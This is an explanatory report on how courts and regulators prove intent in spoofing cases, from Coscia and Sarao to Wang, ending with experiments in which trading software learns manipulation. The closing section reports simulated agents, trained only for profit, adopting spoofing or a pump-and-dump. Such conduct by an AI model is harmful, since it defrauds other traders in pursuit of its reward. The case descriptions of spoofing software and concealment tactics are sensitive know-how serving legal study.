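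In that decision, Judge Kenneth Ripple incorrectly stated that Coscia's cancellations made up 96% of all cancellations in Brent futures on ICE. Coscia later sought a new trial, partly because of errors in the exchanges' data. When Ripple (2021) rejected his appeal in *United States of America v. Michael Coscia*, he explained that the chart behind this figure covered only large orders cancelled after a small order traded on the other side. ICE had taken these orders from a surveillance tool that looked for suspicious trading, and had miscounted them. Coscia's corrected share of those orders was 91%. By his calculation, he was responsible for 0.066% of all Brent cancellations.

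Coscia also said the new data showed that 1,189 traders had a wider gap than he did between their fill rates on small and large orders. Ripple replied, fairly, that this compared the traders' results in single markets with Coscia's average over 17. Even so, the gap alone may have been less unusual than the jury thought. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* notes that the case may not show that statistics alone can support a criminal conviction, because the court also relied on Park's testimony and the design of the programs.

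### Three settlements over the same trading

By the time of the indictment, Coscia had already settled with two regulators and the Chicago exchanges. CFTC (2013) sets out the penalties together:

| Authority | What it found | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FCA | Deliberate layering on ICE that gave a false impression of supply and demand | About $900,000 |
| CFTC | Spoofing in 18 futures contracts | $1.4 million penalty, $1.4 million of profits repaid, one-year trading ban |
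| CME Group's exchanges | Breaches of their rules on fair conduct | $800,000 fine, about $1.3 million of profits repaid, six-month ban |

The CFTC let Coscia count profits he repaid to the exchanges towards what he owed under its order, so adding the two amounts would overstate the total he owed.

The three authorities relied on different evidence. In its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2013), CME Group inferred that Coscia did not intend the large orders to trade. It based this on the imbalance between the two sides, the share of large orders cancelled, and how briefly they were displayed. The FCA used similar figures and the rule that cancelled the large orders after a partial fill.

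The CFTC's *In the Matter of Panther Energy Trading LLC and Michael J. Coscia* relied almost entirely on the software's design. The CFTC reasoned that Coscia had engaged in spoofing because he used an algorithm designed to cancel orders before they traded. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, so nobody challenged this reasoning. The reasoning is too brief to be a workable test, because market makers also design their algorithms to cancel most orders before they trade.

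### Orders that cancel if something happens

On appeal, Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his intentions from theirs. Even a lawful fill-or-kill order includes a rule for cancelling it. If planning to cancel an order in some circumstances counts as intending to cancel it, the spoofing ban would cover nearly every automated order.

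Ripple answered that traders who place lawful orders want them to trade, and cancel them only if some condition arises afterwards. Coscia had "the present intent to always cancel" his large orders. Fill-or-kill and iceberg orders are designed to trade under certain conditions, but Coscia designed his large orders to avoid trading.

Dependence on a later event does not by itself distinguish Coscia's large orders from fill-or-kill orders, because each of his three cancellation rules also depended on one. If the small order filled, the software cancelled the large ones. If it did not fill, the software cancelled everything after about 300 milliseconds. If someone began to take a large order in the meantime, the software cancelled the rest. Together, these rules left the large orders almost no route to a complete fill. A fill-or-kill order, by contrast, is cancelled because nobody was willing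 to trade the full amount.

The market maker from the earlier example offers a useful test. It thinks a contract is worth about $100.05, offers 10 at $100.10 and bids for 200 at $99.90. Its program may well react to the same three events as Coscia's:

| Event | Coscia's software | The market maker's program |
|---|---|---|
| The small order fills | Cancels the large orders, then repeats the pattern in reverse | Cancels the large bid, recalculates, and usually bids again |
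| The large order partly fills | Cancels what is left | Keeps bidding if the price still looks good |
| A set time passes | Cancels everything | Replaces quotes that are out of date |

Suppose a seller sends an order for 90 contracts, at any price down to $99.90. The first 70 go to the bids ahead of the market maker's, and the market maker buys the remaining 20. It has paid 15 cents less than its estimate of their value, so it keeps bidding for the other 180. Software following Coscia's rules would have cancelled those 180 as soon as it learned of the fill. If the seller had instead sent a single order for 270 contracts, either program's bid would have filled completely, because neither program could have reacted in time. Spoofing software can therefore produce an occasional complete fill, and such a fill is weak evidence of what its owner wanted.

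A cautious market maker is harder to classify. It might cancel the remaining 180 contracts because a determined seller may know bad news. Its rules would then match Coscia's on all three events, so Ripple's distinction would not be enough to tell them apart. An investigator would have to ask why the firm displayed 200 contracts if it was going to stop after 20, and whether it applied the same caution to its small orders. If the firm has a good answer, it is more likely to be in the specification than in the code.

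The information that cancellation rules use can also be evidence of intent. The law firm Pillsbury quotes the indictment as alleging that Coscia's software cancelled large orders "without regard to market conditions." His programs did check market conditions before starting a cycle, but none of the three cancellation rules depended on whether a large order was still well priced, which is the main thing an honest market maker needs to know. A market maker's program might also use a simple timer, so this is a reason for suspicion but does not prove intent.

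### Sarao's requests to developers

Navinder Sarao was a London-based trader of E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 index of US shares. He had developers adapt software to his needs. According to an indictment quoted in Melin's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Warned About Illegal Spoofing Activities*, he told a programmer in January 2009 that the system had to be workable "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed."

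That June, CFTC (2015) alleged, Sarao modified a widely used trading platform so it could place four to six very large sell orders at once, one price level apart. When the market moved, the software moved the orders with it, keeping them close enough for other traders to see but several levels away from the best offer. He also used a "cancel if close" function. The Lincoln Daily News reported that it let him place orders near the market, certain that nobody would take them up.

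Either function alone could have an innocent use. A trader hoping to sell into a sudden jump might keep offers a few steps above the market and move them as the price changes. Another trader might withdraw an offer when the price rises quickly towards it, in case buyers have heard some news. But the two functions together make little sense for anyone who wants to sell, because the software would move the offers away when the price rises slowly and cancel them when it rises fast. "Cancel if close" reacted when the price was merely getting close to a large order, which none of Coscia's three cancellation rules did.

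The criminal complaint, reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, describes Sarao's trading on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes. In a little over an hour he placed 135 sell orders of either 188 or 289 contracts and cancelled 132 of them. During a longer period that day, his layered orders made up 20 to 29% of all E-mini contracts on offer. The US authorities said he contributed to the crash but did not blame him outright for it. The effect of his orders on prices has little bearing on why he placed them.

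Sarao at first denied wrongdoing and fought extradition. According to *U.S. accuses London trader of helping cause 2010 "flash crash"* (Holden, 2016), he faced 22 criminal counts by February 2016. He later pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and prosecutors agreed to drop the others. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what his emails and the software proved. The plea also left prosecutors free to ask how much the software's programmers knew.

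### Thakkar and the intent of a toolmaker

Jitesh Thakkar ran Edge Financial Technologies, which had developed trading software for Sarao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* records that a grand jury indicted him in February 2018 on one count of conspiracy to commit spoofing and two counts of spoofing. The government alleged that he had helped Sarao place the orders, not that he had placed any himself.

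The case centred on a "back-of-the-book" function, which kept Sarao's large orders last in line to be filled at their price. Most traders want to be near the front of the queue. A trader who keeps giving up his place makes a large order less likely to trade but no less visible, so choosing to use the function on large orders is good evidence of the trader's intent. The function is weaker evidence of its programmer's intent, because the programmer may not know which orders the customer will use it for or whether the customer intends to cancel them.

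According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2019), the spoofing counts required the government to prove that Thakkar knew, or at least had reason to know, that Sarao was using the software to spoof, and that Thakkar had given him substantial help. The conspiracy count required an agreement between them. On 4 April 2019, after several days of testimony, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because the government had not produced enough evidence of an agreement.

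The jury could not agree on the other two counts, and the judge declared a mistrial on 9 April. Ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal. Two weeks later, the government decided not to try him again (Perkins Coie, *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case*, 2019).

The government could not convince most of the jurors that Thakkar knew what Sarao was doing, although the software itself was not in doubt and Sarao had already pleaded guilty. The divided jury does not establish that Thakkar was unaware, and the case does not protect programmers in general. A programmer who receives a written request for an order that always goes to the back of the queue learns how the function should work. If the customer adds that he wants time to cancel before anyone trades with the order, the programmer also learns what the function is for.

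Prosecutors had made a similar distinction in Coscia's case. They never charged Park, although he had built both programs and written down the request for a decoy. Thakkar argued that the decision not to charge Park made his own prosecution unfairly selective. Ripple quotes the government's answer that Park's testimony did not show he knew Coscia intended to spoof, and that Coscia had never suggested to him that he was doing anything wrong.

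Coscia then sought a new trial, arguing from this answer that the government had changed its view of Park's evidence. Ripple held that Park's state of mind was irrelevant to Coscia's. This seems right, since a programmer can accurately record an instruction without realising that it is unlawful. But the government's position on Park looks generous, because he had understood that the large orders were meant to provoke other algorithms and were designed not to fill.

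Besides the Department of Justice's case, the CFTC brought a civil case against Thakkar and his company for aiding and abetting. The lawyer Stacie Hartman describes this as an extension of spoofing liability beyond people who trade. Even under the civil standard of proof, the CFTC would have needed evidence of what Thakkar knew.

### Athena Capital and trading at the close

Internal messages can also help to prove manipulation when the orders are executed. In October 2014 the SEC settled a case against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm. The SEC found that in the second half of 2009 Athena had pushed the closing prices of Nasdaq-listed shares in its own favour by trading heavily in the last two seconds of the day.

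Nasdaq sets its closing price in an auction and announces beforehand whether there are more buyers or sellers. If there were too many buyers, Athena would offer to sell to them in the auction and buy the shares it needed in the ordinary market before the close. This strategy is lawful, and it requires the firm to buy before the auction. The SEC objected because Athena left enough of its buying until the last moment to move the price.

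Suppose a firm has agreed to sell 10,000 shares at the closing price and has already bought 8,000 at $20.00. It buys the other 2,000 in the final two seconds of trading at an average of $20.03, which raises the closing price to $20.05. The late purchases cost $60 more than they would have at $20.00, but the firm receives $500 more for the 10,000 shares.

Athena's staff called the algorithm that made these last-second trades "Gravy." The SEC's order quotes an email in which one manager told another to "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size," and others referring to "owning the game." The SEC took the emails as evidence that Athena knew how strongly its trades affected prices, though they are less explicit than Coscia's instructions to Park. The remark about size could be innocent, because a firm that has to cover a sale needs to buy enough shares. "Owning the game" is harder to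 explain as a comment on covering a position, and Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq volume in the affected shares in the final seconds. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, so no court decided what the emails meant.

### What investigators should preserve

The most useful records are those that connect a purpose to a rule in the code, and the rule to particular orders. Firms can lose or overwrite them easily, and the people under investigation may have a motive to destroy them. The Da Vinci traders, for example, said they had deleted the program that generated their trading signals. Investigators should therefore secure at least these records early:

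| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Specifications and programmers' notes | What the customer asked for and what reason he gave |
| Every version of the code, with the dates it ran | Which cancellation rules applied to a particular order |
| Changes to settings, with the time and the person responsible | Whether someone adjusted the software to avoid fills |
| Test results | What the developers measured and what they regarded as success |
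| Emails, chats and recorded calls, including those with outside developers | Whether the people involved understood what the software was for |

The same code may be used for honest trading or for spoofing depending on its settings, which are easy to overlook. Suppose a program at first leaves large bids in the book for up to ten seconds, and 4% of them fill. One of these fills loses $30,000. That afternoon, the trader cuts the time limit to 0.3 seconds and doubles the size of the bids. Anyone who examined only the final settings would see a short time limit, which many market makers also use. The history of changes shows that the trader responded to the loss by making the bids larger and harder to trade with. An honest trader worried about the loss would more naturally have made them smaller.

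Test results can be just as revealing. A market maker's developers would normally want to know whether the contracts bought through large bids made money. If the developers measured only how often the small offer filled when they tested a large bid, and treated any fill of the large bid as an error, they probably did not expect to trade the large bid.

Investigators should also look for the program's own log of why it cancelled each order. In the Mizuho case, the tribunal had to judge from the timing whether fills on small orders had prompted the traders to cancel large ones. A program can record which rule triggered each cancellation. If the log shows that the program cancelled a large bid because its estimate of value had fallen, that supports an innocent explanation even if the small offer filled at almost the same moment. The log's timestamps have to match the exchange's clock closely,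 since Coscia's whole cycle took less than a second.

These records can also protect honest firms. A market maker that wrote down in advance why it bids for 200 contracts, and what would make it withdraw the bid, has much better evidence than one that has to reconstruct its reasons years later. A specification can be written to mislead, so investigators should check it against the code and the trades. They should also be careful with messages, because people who know their emails are being kept may discuss the real purpose in person, and a trader who writes about moving the market may be joking.

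## What separates convictions from acquittals and dropped cases

Few investigators find evidence as explicit as the notes Coscia's programmer kept. But in the US trials that ended in conviction, the jury heard the order data explained either by someone who had worked with the trader or in the trader's own words. Such evidence has not guaranteed a conviction, and some cases failed for reasons that may have had little to do with intent.

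### Smith and Nowak: colleagues who had done the same

Michael Nowak ran JPMorgan's precious metals desk, and Gregg Smith, its top gold trader, sat next to him. Both placed their orders by hand. At their three-week trial in 2022, they barely disputed that their orders followed the spoofing pattern, but argued that honest trading could produce it too. The jury therefore had to decide mainly what they had intended.

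The prosecution's expert, the finance professor Kumar Venkataraman, analysed 100 trading episodes in which 0.18% of the contracts in Smith's suspect orders traded, compared with 79.11% of those on the opposite side. Nowak's figures were 0.22% and 90.11%. Venkataraman said that a trader who wanted the large orders to trade would have had no economic reason to keep placing them this way.

Three former colleagues who admitted spoofing also testified. John Edmonds said Smith and Nowak had taught him to spoof, and Smith had explained the method by saying "size moves the market." According to Kirsch, Edmonds heard Smith complain when other traders filled his suspect orders. Another colleague, Christian Trunz, saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen after a fill. These reactions are probably better evidence than the fill rates. Smith's large orders rarely traded, so the jury could learn little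 from the order data about how he felt when they did. A trader who had wanted to buy would normally be pleased by a fill, although he might be angry if the price fell immediately afterwards.

The evidence against Nowak was less vivid. Trunz said that Nowak had coached him before a compliance review, telling him, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." An honest manager might say the same thing, so the remark was incriminating only if the jury believed Trunz that both of them had been spoofing.

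The colleagues were cooperating with the authorities, so they had a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear. But their accounts agreed with each other and with the data, and some of the evidence didn't depend on their memories. Trunz had written in a chat message that Smith was "bidding up on the futures trying to get some off", which describes someone buying in order to sell. The colleagues also looked at charts of particular episodes and said that, in their opinion, Smith and Nowak had not meant to trade the large orders. The appeals court allowed these opinions, but they add less than the colleagues' accounts of what they saw and heard on the desk, because they interpret data the jury already had.

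Even with all this evidence, the jury announced after a week that it could not agree. The judge told the jurors to keep trying, and two days later they found both men guilty of spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation but acquitted them of conspiracy. Prosecutors had also, unusually, charged the traders under the federal racketeering law, but that charge failed too, according to *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme* (Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

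### What the appeals court decided about intent

Smith and Nowak argued on appeal that spoofing required an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the evidence showed, at most, a plan to cancel the large orders if the small ones filled. Kirsch replied that the trial judge had told the jurors that unconditional intent was required, and they had still convicted the defendants.

He also thought the word "unconditional" was unnecessary. Following Ripple's opinion in Coscia's case, he asked whether the traders had designed the large orders to avoid being filled. A spoofer who waits for his small order to fill before cancelling is carrying out his plan, since cancelling earlier would be pointless. The defendants' argument would have excused nearly every spoofer, including Coscia.

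On appeal, judges ask only whether any rational jury could have convicted, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. Kirsch held that circumstantial evidence can be enough, and that a jury need not accept an innocent explanation merely because it fits the facts. His ruling that the evidence was sufficient does not mean that every jury should convict on similar evidence.

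The traders' other main argument was that spoofing is not fraud, because the people who traded with them received the contracts they had paid for. The Supreme Court had recently rejected this kind of argument in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). The defendant there had won public painting contracts by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Court held that tricking someone into a contract can be fraud even if the victim loses no money. Kirsch applied this to spoofing and added that the traders would have lost anyway, because an order implies an intention to trade.

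The law firm Quinn Emanuel says this reasoning may be too simple, partly on the familiar ground that the traders had to honour any order that someone accepted. In practice, the ruling lets one finding about intent support several charges. Smith and Nowak accepted that all their convictions depended on whether they had spoofed.

The separate trial of their former colleague Christopher Jordan shows that admitting the intent leaves little room for a defence. Jordan had told an FBI agent that he placed large orders intending to cancel them, in order "to mislead the market." Years earlier he had sworn to the CFTC that he never placed an order he did not intend to execute. At trial he argued that he had lacked criminal intent, but the jury convicted him. He had also told the agent that he had not thought he was doing anything wrong, but the judge did not let him introduce that remark because ignorance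 of the law is no defence to wire fraud.

### Vorley and Chanu: a divided verdict

James Vorley and Cedric Chanu, who traded precious metals futures for Deutsche Bank, also placed their orders by hand. Their lawyers sought dismissal partly on the ground that Coscia had used a program that cancelled nearly every large order, whereas nobody accused Vorley and Chanu of using a "spoofing machine". Tharp (2019), in *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the speed of the trading did not necessarily matter if the traders had misrepresented their intentions when they placed the orders.

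At the trial in September 2020, prosecutors presented 61 episodes. Venkataraman was again the main expert, and he also analysed a much larger set of trades, from August 2009 to July 2013. The rulings reprinted in the *Appendix* (Flaum and Tharp, 2022) to the traders' Supreme Court petition give these fill rates:

| Orders measured | Suspect orders | Opposite-side orders |
|---|---|---|
| Both traders, 61 selected episodes | About 0.2% | Nearly 90% |
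| Vorley, 1,616 groups of ten-contract orders | 1.8% | 60% |
| Chanu, 1,191 groups of ten-contract orders | 0.4% | 57.9% |

The last two rows are more informative because Venkataraman defined those groups by the size of the orders and the presence of an iceberg order on the other side, and there is no sign that he required the large orders to have been cancelled. As expected, the gap is smaller than in the selected episodes, but Vorley's opposite-side orders were still 33 times as likely to fill as his suspect orders.

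Venkataraman also found that in the 61 episodes the iceberg orders filled about ten times as fast when suspect orders were on the opposite side of the book. The iceberg orders were in the book for a total of three and a half hours, and about a third of their value traded during the ten minutes when suspect orders were also present. Prosecutors had chosen these episodes, so the usual effect was probably smaller.

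Little money was at stake in each episode. On 12 February 2010, for example, Vorley was trying to buy fifteen gold contracts and had four left to buy. He placed eleven visible offers of ten contracts each, which made up 58.8% of the visible order book. The midpoint between the best bid and the best offer fell from about $1,088.45 to $1,088.30 an ounce, and his last four contracts filled almost immediately. Each contract covers 100 ounces, so a fall of 15 cents on four contracts was worth $60.

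Another trader on the desk, David Liew, had pleaded guilty and testified that Vorley and Chanu had taught him to spoof. His most useful evidence concerned a desk rule that only one trader was supposed to be active in a market at a time, so that colleagues would not trade against each other. If Liew was selling gold and Vorley wanted to buy some, Vorley would normally tell him, and they would settle the difference inside the bank. When Vorley instead placed large bids on the exchange without telling him and quickly cancelled them, Liew inferred that the bids were there to help him sell. This is better evidence than a low fill rate because it shows something an honest trader on that desk would have done differently.

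Some of the traders' messages were stronger evidence of intent than others. In 2007 Vorley had complained to a trader at another bank that "spoofing" by the Swiss bank UBS was illegal. His lawyers said he meant a different practice, in which banks telephoned each other for prices and disguised whether they were buyers or sellers. In 2011, when a colleague pointed out that Vorley was buying gold when he should have been selling it, Vorley replied that he was "spoofing it up, ahem ahem". He later told the bank that this was a joke and that he had been confused. Either explanation could be true. Chanu's messages are harder to explain. When a colleague asked whether he was flashing bids to help him sell, Chanu confirmed that he was, "just to trigger" an algorithm.

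The defence argued it was implausible that the two defendants had manipulated the market for five years in front of managers and compliance officers. Liew answered that spoofing felt commonplace on the desk and that he had not expected to be caught. A compliance officer said that someone standing behind a trader could hardly tell what the trader was doing. Openness is some evidence that a trader thinks his conduct is acceptable, but little evidence of whether he wants his orders to trade.

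For the fraud charge, prosecutors also had to show that other traders understood an order as a sign that someone wanted to trade, and that this could influence their decisions. An exchange official testified that the rules required traders to place orders only if they wanted them filled. A trader from Citadel said that his firm's programs treated orders in the book as genuine when estimating a fair price.

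The jurors sent several notes saying they were deadlocked, then acquitted both men of conspiracy. They convicted Vorley on three counts of wire fraud and Chanu on seven. The indictment had sixteen wire fraud counts, each about a specific incident, and the jurors convicted neither man on six of them. The judge sentenced each man to a year and a day in prison.

Nobody knows why the jurors convicted on some counts and acquitted on others. Vorley's knowledge of the rules does not seem to explain the split, because they acquitted him on the only count about trading after September 2012, when the bank had trained its staff on the new spoofing ban. The form of the orders may have mattered, since most of the later episodes that prosecutors presented involved a single order for about 100 contracts instead of a series of small ones. Liew had said that spoofers used several small orders to make their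 interest look more genuine, so the jury may have found a single large order less obviously deceptive. Whatever their reasons, the jurors do not seem to have treated the overall pattern as proof of every episode in it.

### Flotron and the conspiracy charge

Two years earlier, prosecutors had lost a similar case in Connecticut against Andre Flotron, who had traded precious metals for UBS for nearly 30 years. The prosecutors had trading records and testimony from a former junior colleague, but the jury acquitted him on 25 April 2018 after four hours. Rubin (2018), in *Ex-UBS Metals Trader Acquitted in Spoofing Case*, called this the first acquittal in a spoofing case since the practice became illegal in 2010.

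The jury in Flotron's trial decided only whether he had conspired to commit commodities fraud, because the judge had thrown out six other charges before trial, including spoofing itself. *Breaking Down The 2nd Criminal Spoofing Trial* (Histed, Martinez and Bond, 2018) explains that the jurors may have believed that he never spoofed, that he spoofed without intending to defraud anyone, or that he spoofed with that intent but had no agreement with anyone else. The acquittal therefore does not establish that prosecutors need more direct evidence of intent, although legal experts saw it as a warning about prosecuting without such evidence, according to Law360's *Ex-Trader's Acquittal Shines Spotlight On Evidence Of Intent* (2018).

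The later trials make the last possibility more plausible. The juries that convicted Smith, Nowak, Vorley and Chanu of fraud acquitted them of conspiracy, and the judge in Thakkar's trial also found too little evidence of an agreement. If prosecutors had charged the four convicted men only with conspiracy, all four would have gone free, and lawyers might now cite their cases as proof that colleagues' testimony does not persuade juries.

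Conspiracy may be hard to prove in these cases because a trader can learn to spoof by watching the person at the next desk, without any agreement between them. The Deutsche Bank jury took a strict view of what counts as agreement. It convicted Vorley over an episode in which he and Chanu had traded opposite Liew, but found no conspiracy.

### Wilson and DRW: bids the firm wanted filled

In the same year, the CFTC lost a contested civil case, *CFTC v. Wilson*, in which it accused the trading firm DRW and its founder, Donald Wilson, of price manipulation, not spoofing. The CFTC lost because it could not show that the bids they placed in 2011 were anything other than genuine offers to buy.

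DRW held futures based on interest-rate swaps, which are agreements to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. Holders settled gains and losses in cash every day. DRW received cash when interest rates rose, so it could invest it at higher rates, and paid cash when rates fell and borrowing was cheaper. It calculated that this advantage made the futures worth more than ordinary swaps, whose prices the exchange used as a guide.

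Hardly anyone traded the futures, so the exchange took bids into account when it set the daily settlement price. DRW's bids during the period used to set that price raised it, which increased the payments DRW received on futures it already held. To the CFTC, DRW appeared to be bidding to move the price in its own favour.

Judge Richard Sullivan, who heard the case without a jury, ruled for the defendants. He held that the CFTC had to prove an intent to create an artificial price, and that wanting to affect the price was not enough. DRW believed the contract was worth more than its bids and would have welcomed a seller, so the bids gave the market accurate information about what at least one buyer would pay.

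The legal test in the DRW case differed from the one for spoofing, which does not require an artificial price. The case is still useful because DRW had much of what investigators look for in a spoofer, including unfilled bids, a position that gained from them, and an interest in moving the price. But it also had a reason to buy that others could check with arithmetic. The Mizuho traders gave reasons too, but the tribunal found that these did not fit the sizes or timing of their orders.

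### Logista: a case dropped before judgment

The CFTC's case against the energy trading firm Logista Advisors and its chief executive, Andrew Serotta, ended without a ruling on his intent. CFTC (2023) alleged that between January and April 2020 he placed hundreds of large orders that he meant to cancel. The orders were for crude oil and natural gas calendar spreads, which combine buying futures for one month with selling them for another. The suspect orders averaged more than 80% of the contracts waiting at their price. Logista had settled an earlier CFTC case in 2017 over its failure to supervise an employee who had spoofed.

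The complaint survived an early attempt to dismiss it. In September 2025, after both sides had exchanged documents, the defendants asked the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Bott (2025), in *Energy Trader Tries To Sink CFTC Spoofing Case*, reports their central argument, which was that the CFTC had no evidence that Serotta intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) gives three supporting points:

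- The documents did not support the CFTC's theory.
- The CFTC relied mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures.
- The suspect orders looked the same as Serotta's other orders, and the same as orders from similar traders in a fast-moving market.

The third point is the most important because, if it was correct, the CFTC had no measure that could distinguish spoofed orders from ordinary ones, and showing the same pattern hundreds of times would not have helped its case. The high share of contracts at one price is weak evidence by itself, because any large order in a thin market would produce it. The complaint about the economist matters less. Venkataraman was also an academic, but in his trials people who had traded on the same desks supported his interpretation. Logista's lawyers, by contrast, had retained an experienced energy trader, according to Cornerstone Research's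 *CFTC Drops Lawsuit in Spoofing Case*.

On 15 December 2025 the CFTC agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own costs, and the defendants gave up any claim to recover theirs. The dismissal is consistent with weak evidence of intent but does not prove that the evidence was weak, because no judge ruled on the defendants' arguments and the CFTC may have had other reasons for ending the case. Logista Advisors (2025) thanked "legislative and regulatory offices" for listening to its concerns, so the firm had also been making its case outside court.

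### Wang and Lebental

The evidence against Mingran Wang, who founded the fund manager Greenroots Capital Management, was the opposite. On 25 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that he had pleaded guilty to securities fraud, and the SEC announced a parallel civil case, which he had agreed to settle. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026) describes more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024. The spoofing brought in about $1.3 million, or roughly $430 per instance.

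Wang traded the US-listed certificates of more than 150 foreign companies, choosing ones that few people traded, so that a small number of orders could move the price. The authorities alleged that he placed the suspect orders through one broker and the genuine orders through another, often in his wife's name, so neither broker could see the whole pattern.

According to the government, notes on his computer said that the "[m]ost important thing is to hide". They included instructions to vary the pattern, change the securities he traded and trade less often, even if he earned less. They also included a cover story and a plan to say he did not know what layering or spoofing was. An honest trader might hide his strategy from competitors, but he would have no reason to plan to deny knowing what spoofing was. The two books about stock manipulation that investigators found at his home are much weaker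 evidence, since people read about crimes for many reasons. The same caution applies to search histories, which Sullivan & Cromwell mentions as another possible source of such evidence.

The CFTC's May 2026 settlement with Sidney Lebental shows much less about proof. He had run a desk trading interest-rate products at a large financial institution in New York. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged 'spoofing' in Treasury futures market* (2026) says the CFTC found that he had spoofed about 50 times between January and September 2019. He agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading futures and similar products for a month, without admitting or denying the findings.

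Most of his suspect orders were in one Treasury bond future, but the trades they helped were in related futures and in Treasury bonds themselves. Investigators usually look for an opposite-side order in the same order book, which would have missed these trades. Fifty occasions in nine months are also a much smaller statistical sample than Vorley's 1,616 groups of orders. A court might have wanted other evidence of intent, but he settled, so no court had to decide.

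### The cases compared

The table leaves out order data because nearly all of these cases relied on it.

| Case | Type | Other evidence about intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Criminal | Programmer's testimony and notes; design of the software | Convicted on all counts |
| Smith and Nowak | Criminal | Three colleagues; chats | Convicted, but acquitted of conspiracy |
| Jordan | Criminal | His admission to the FBI | Convicted |
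| Vorley and Chanu | Criminal | One colleague; chats; a desk rule they ignored | Convicted on some fraud counts; acquitted of others and of conspiracy |
| Flotron | Criminal | A former colleague | Acquitted of conspiracy, the only charge tried |
| Thakkar | Criminal | Design of software he had built for someone else | Acquitted of conspiracy; jury divided on the rest |
| Wang | Criminal and civil | Private notes; use of two brokers | Pleaded guilty; settled with the SEC |
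| Mizuho traders | Civil (UK) | Explanations that did not fit their orders | Bans and penalties upheld |
| Wilson and DRW | Civil | A valuation that supported their explanation | Judge ruled for the defendants |
| Logista | Civil | None, according to the defence | CFTC dropped the case |
| Oystacher | Civil | Mainly order data | Settled |
| Lebental | Civil | Never tested in court | Settled |

None of the US juries convicted anyone on order data alone. The UK tribunal found against the Mizuho traders without a witness or message that revealed their purpose, but it applied the lower civil standard of proof and had heard the traders explain themselves at length. The difference between Mizuho and DRW suggests that the quality of the innocent explanation matters a great deal when no insider testifies against the trader.

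The record of convictions doesn't establish that juries require an insider, because prosecutors choose which cases to bring and may avoid those without one. Suppose that juries would convict in 70% of cases with an insider and 60% of cases without. If prosecutors brought ten cases with an insider and one without, they would win about seven with an insider and at most one without, and insiders would look essential even though they made little difference.

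Settlements provide even less information. The law firm Rahman Ravelli found that nearly all of the CFTC's spoofing actions in 2020 were uncontested. A trader may settle because the evidence is overwhelming, or because the penalty is smaller than the cost of a trial. FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end* reports that Smith agreed to pay $200,000 to end the CFTC's separate civil case against him. A jury had already convicted him. Lebental agreed to pay the same amount, although no court had examined the evidence. The size of a settlement is therefore a poor guide to how well the authorities could have proved intent.

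The convictions are also not fully independent of each other. All came from federal courts in the Chicago area, under the same appeals court. Smith, Nowak, Jordan, Vorley and Chanu all traded precious metals by hand at large banks during overlapping years. Venkataraman testified against four of them, and the same FBI agent testified at Jordan's trial and at the trial of Vorley and Chanu. Prosecutors had found a method that worked for one kind of trading desk, where colleagues sat within earshot and talked about what they were doing. The cases provide little guidance on how a jury would treat a trader who worked alone, wrote nothing down and varied his orders as recommended in Wang's notes.

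## Whether learned trading agents discover manipulation

If a learned trading agent spoofs, there may be no plan to find in messages or in testimony from colleagues or programmers. How much this matters depends on whether software trained only to make money learns to manipulate markets. It has done so in several experiments, but only in simulated markets. The designers also always supplied some of what the manipulation required: a ready-made spoofing action, other traders who were easy to mislead, or a price formula that made manipulation profitable.

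### Early experiments

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader who can use spoofing as she tries to increase the value of a portfolio of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The model resembles a small board game. Each square is a level of growth, and the trader moves between squares by buying or selling one of the contracts. An obstacle on one square represents a contract that is hard to trade. She can trade honestly, do nothing, or use a spoofing version of any trade, which can move the obstacle out of her way. She loses one point for most moves and gains one for reaching the target.

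A program calculated the best actions in each square. When honest and manipulative trades carried the same point deduction, spoofing was among the best actions in most squares, and from one square it reached the target in two moves instead of four. When the designers added fines that raised the deduction for manipulative actions to 4.53 points, only honest actions remained worthwhile. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it was among the best actions in several squares even when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten. The program did not have to discover spoofing, because the designers had written both the action and its effect into the rules.

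In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) let the software do only one of three things at each step, which were to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. It traded against 900 simulated traders, who based their orders on the share's true value, the recent price trend and chance. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, began with 10,000 random lists of 800 choices each. It kept the most profitable lists, combined and altered them to replace many of the others, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

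In the winning list, the software bought heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. The simulated traders treated the rise as a trend and bought too, so the price kept rising after the software had slowed its own buying. The software then sold at the higher price. This pattern is known as a pump and dump.

Mizuta also ran the search with fixed prices that the software's trades could not move. This time the best list simply bought shares that were below their true value. Developers also use fixed prices when they backtest a strategy, which means calculating what it would have earned at historical prices. An agent cannot learn to profit by moving prices if prices never respond to its trades, so backtesting is safer in this respect than a realistic simulation. But that protection ends if the agent keeps learning after a firm connects it to a real market.

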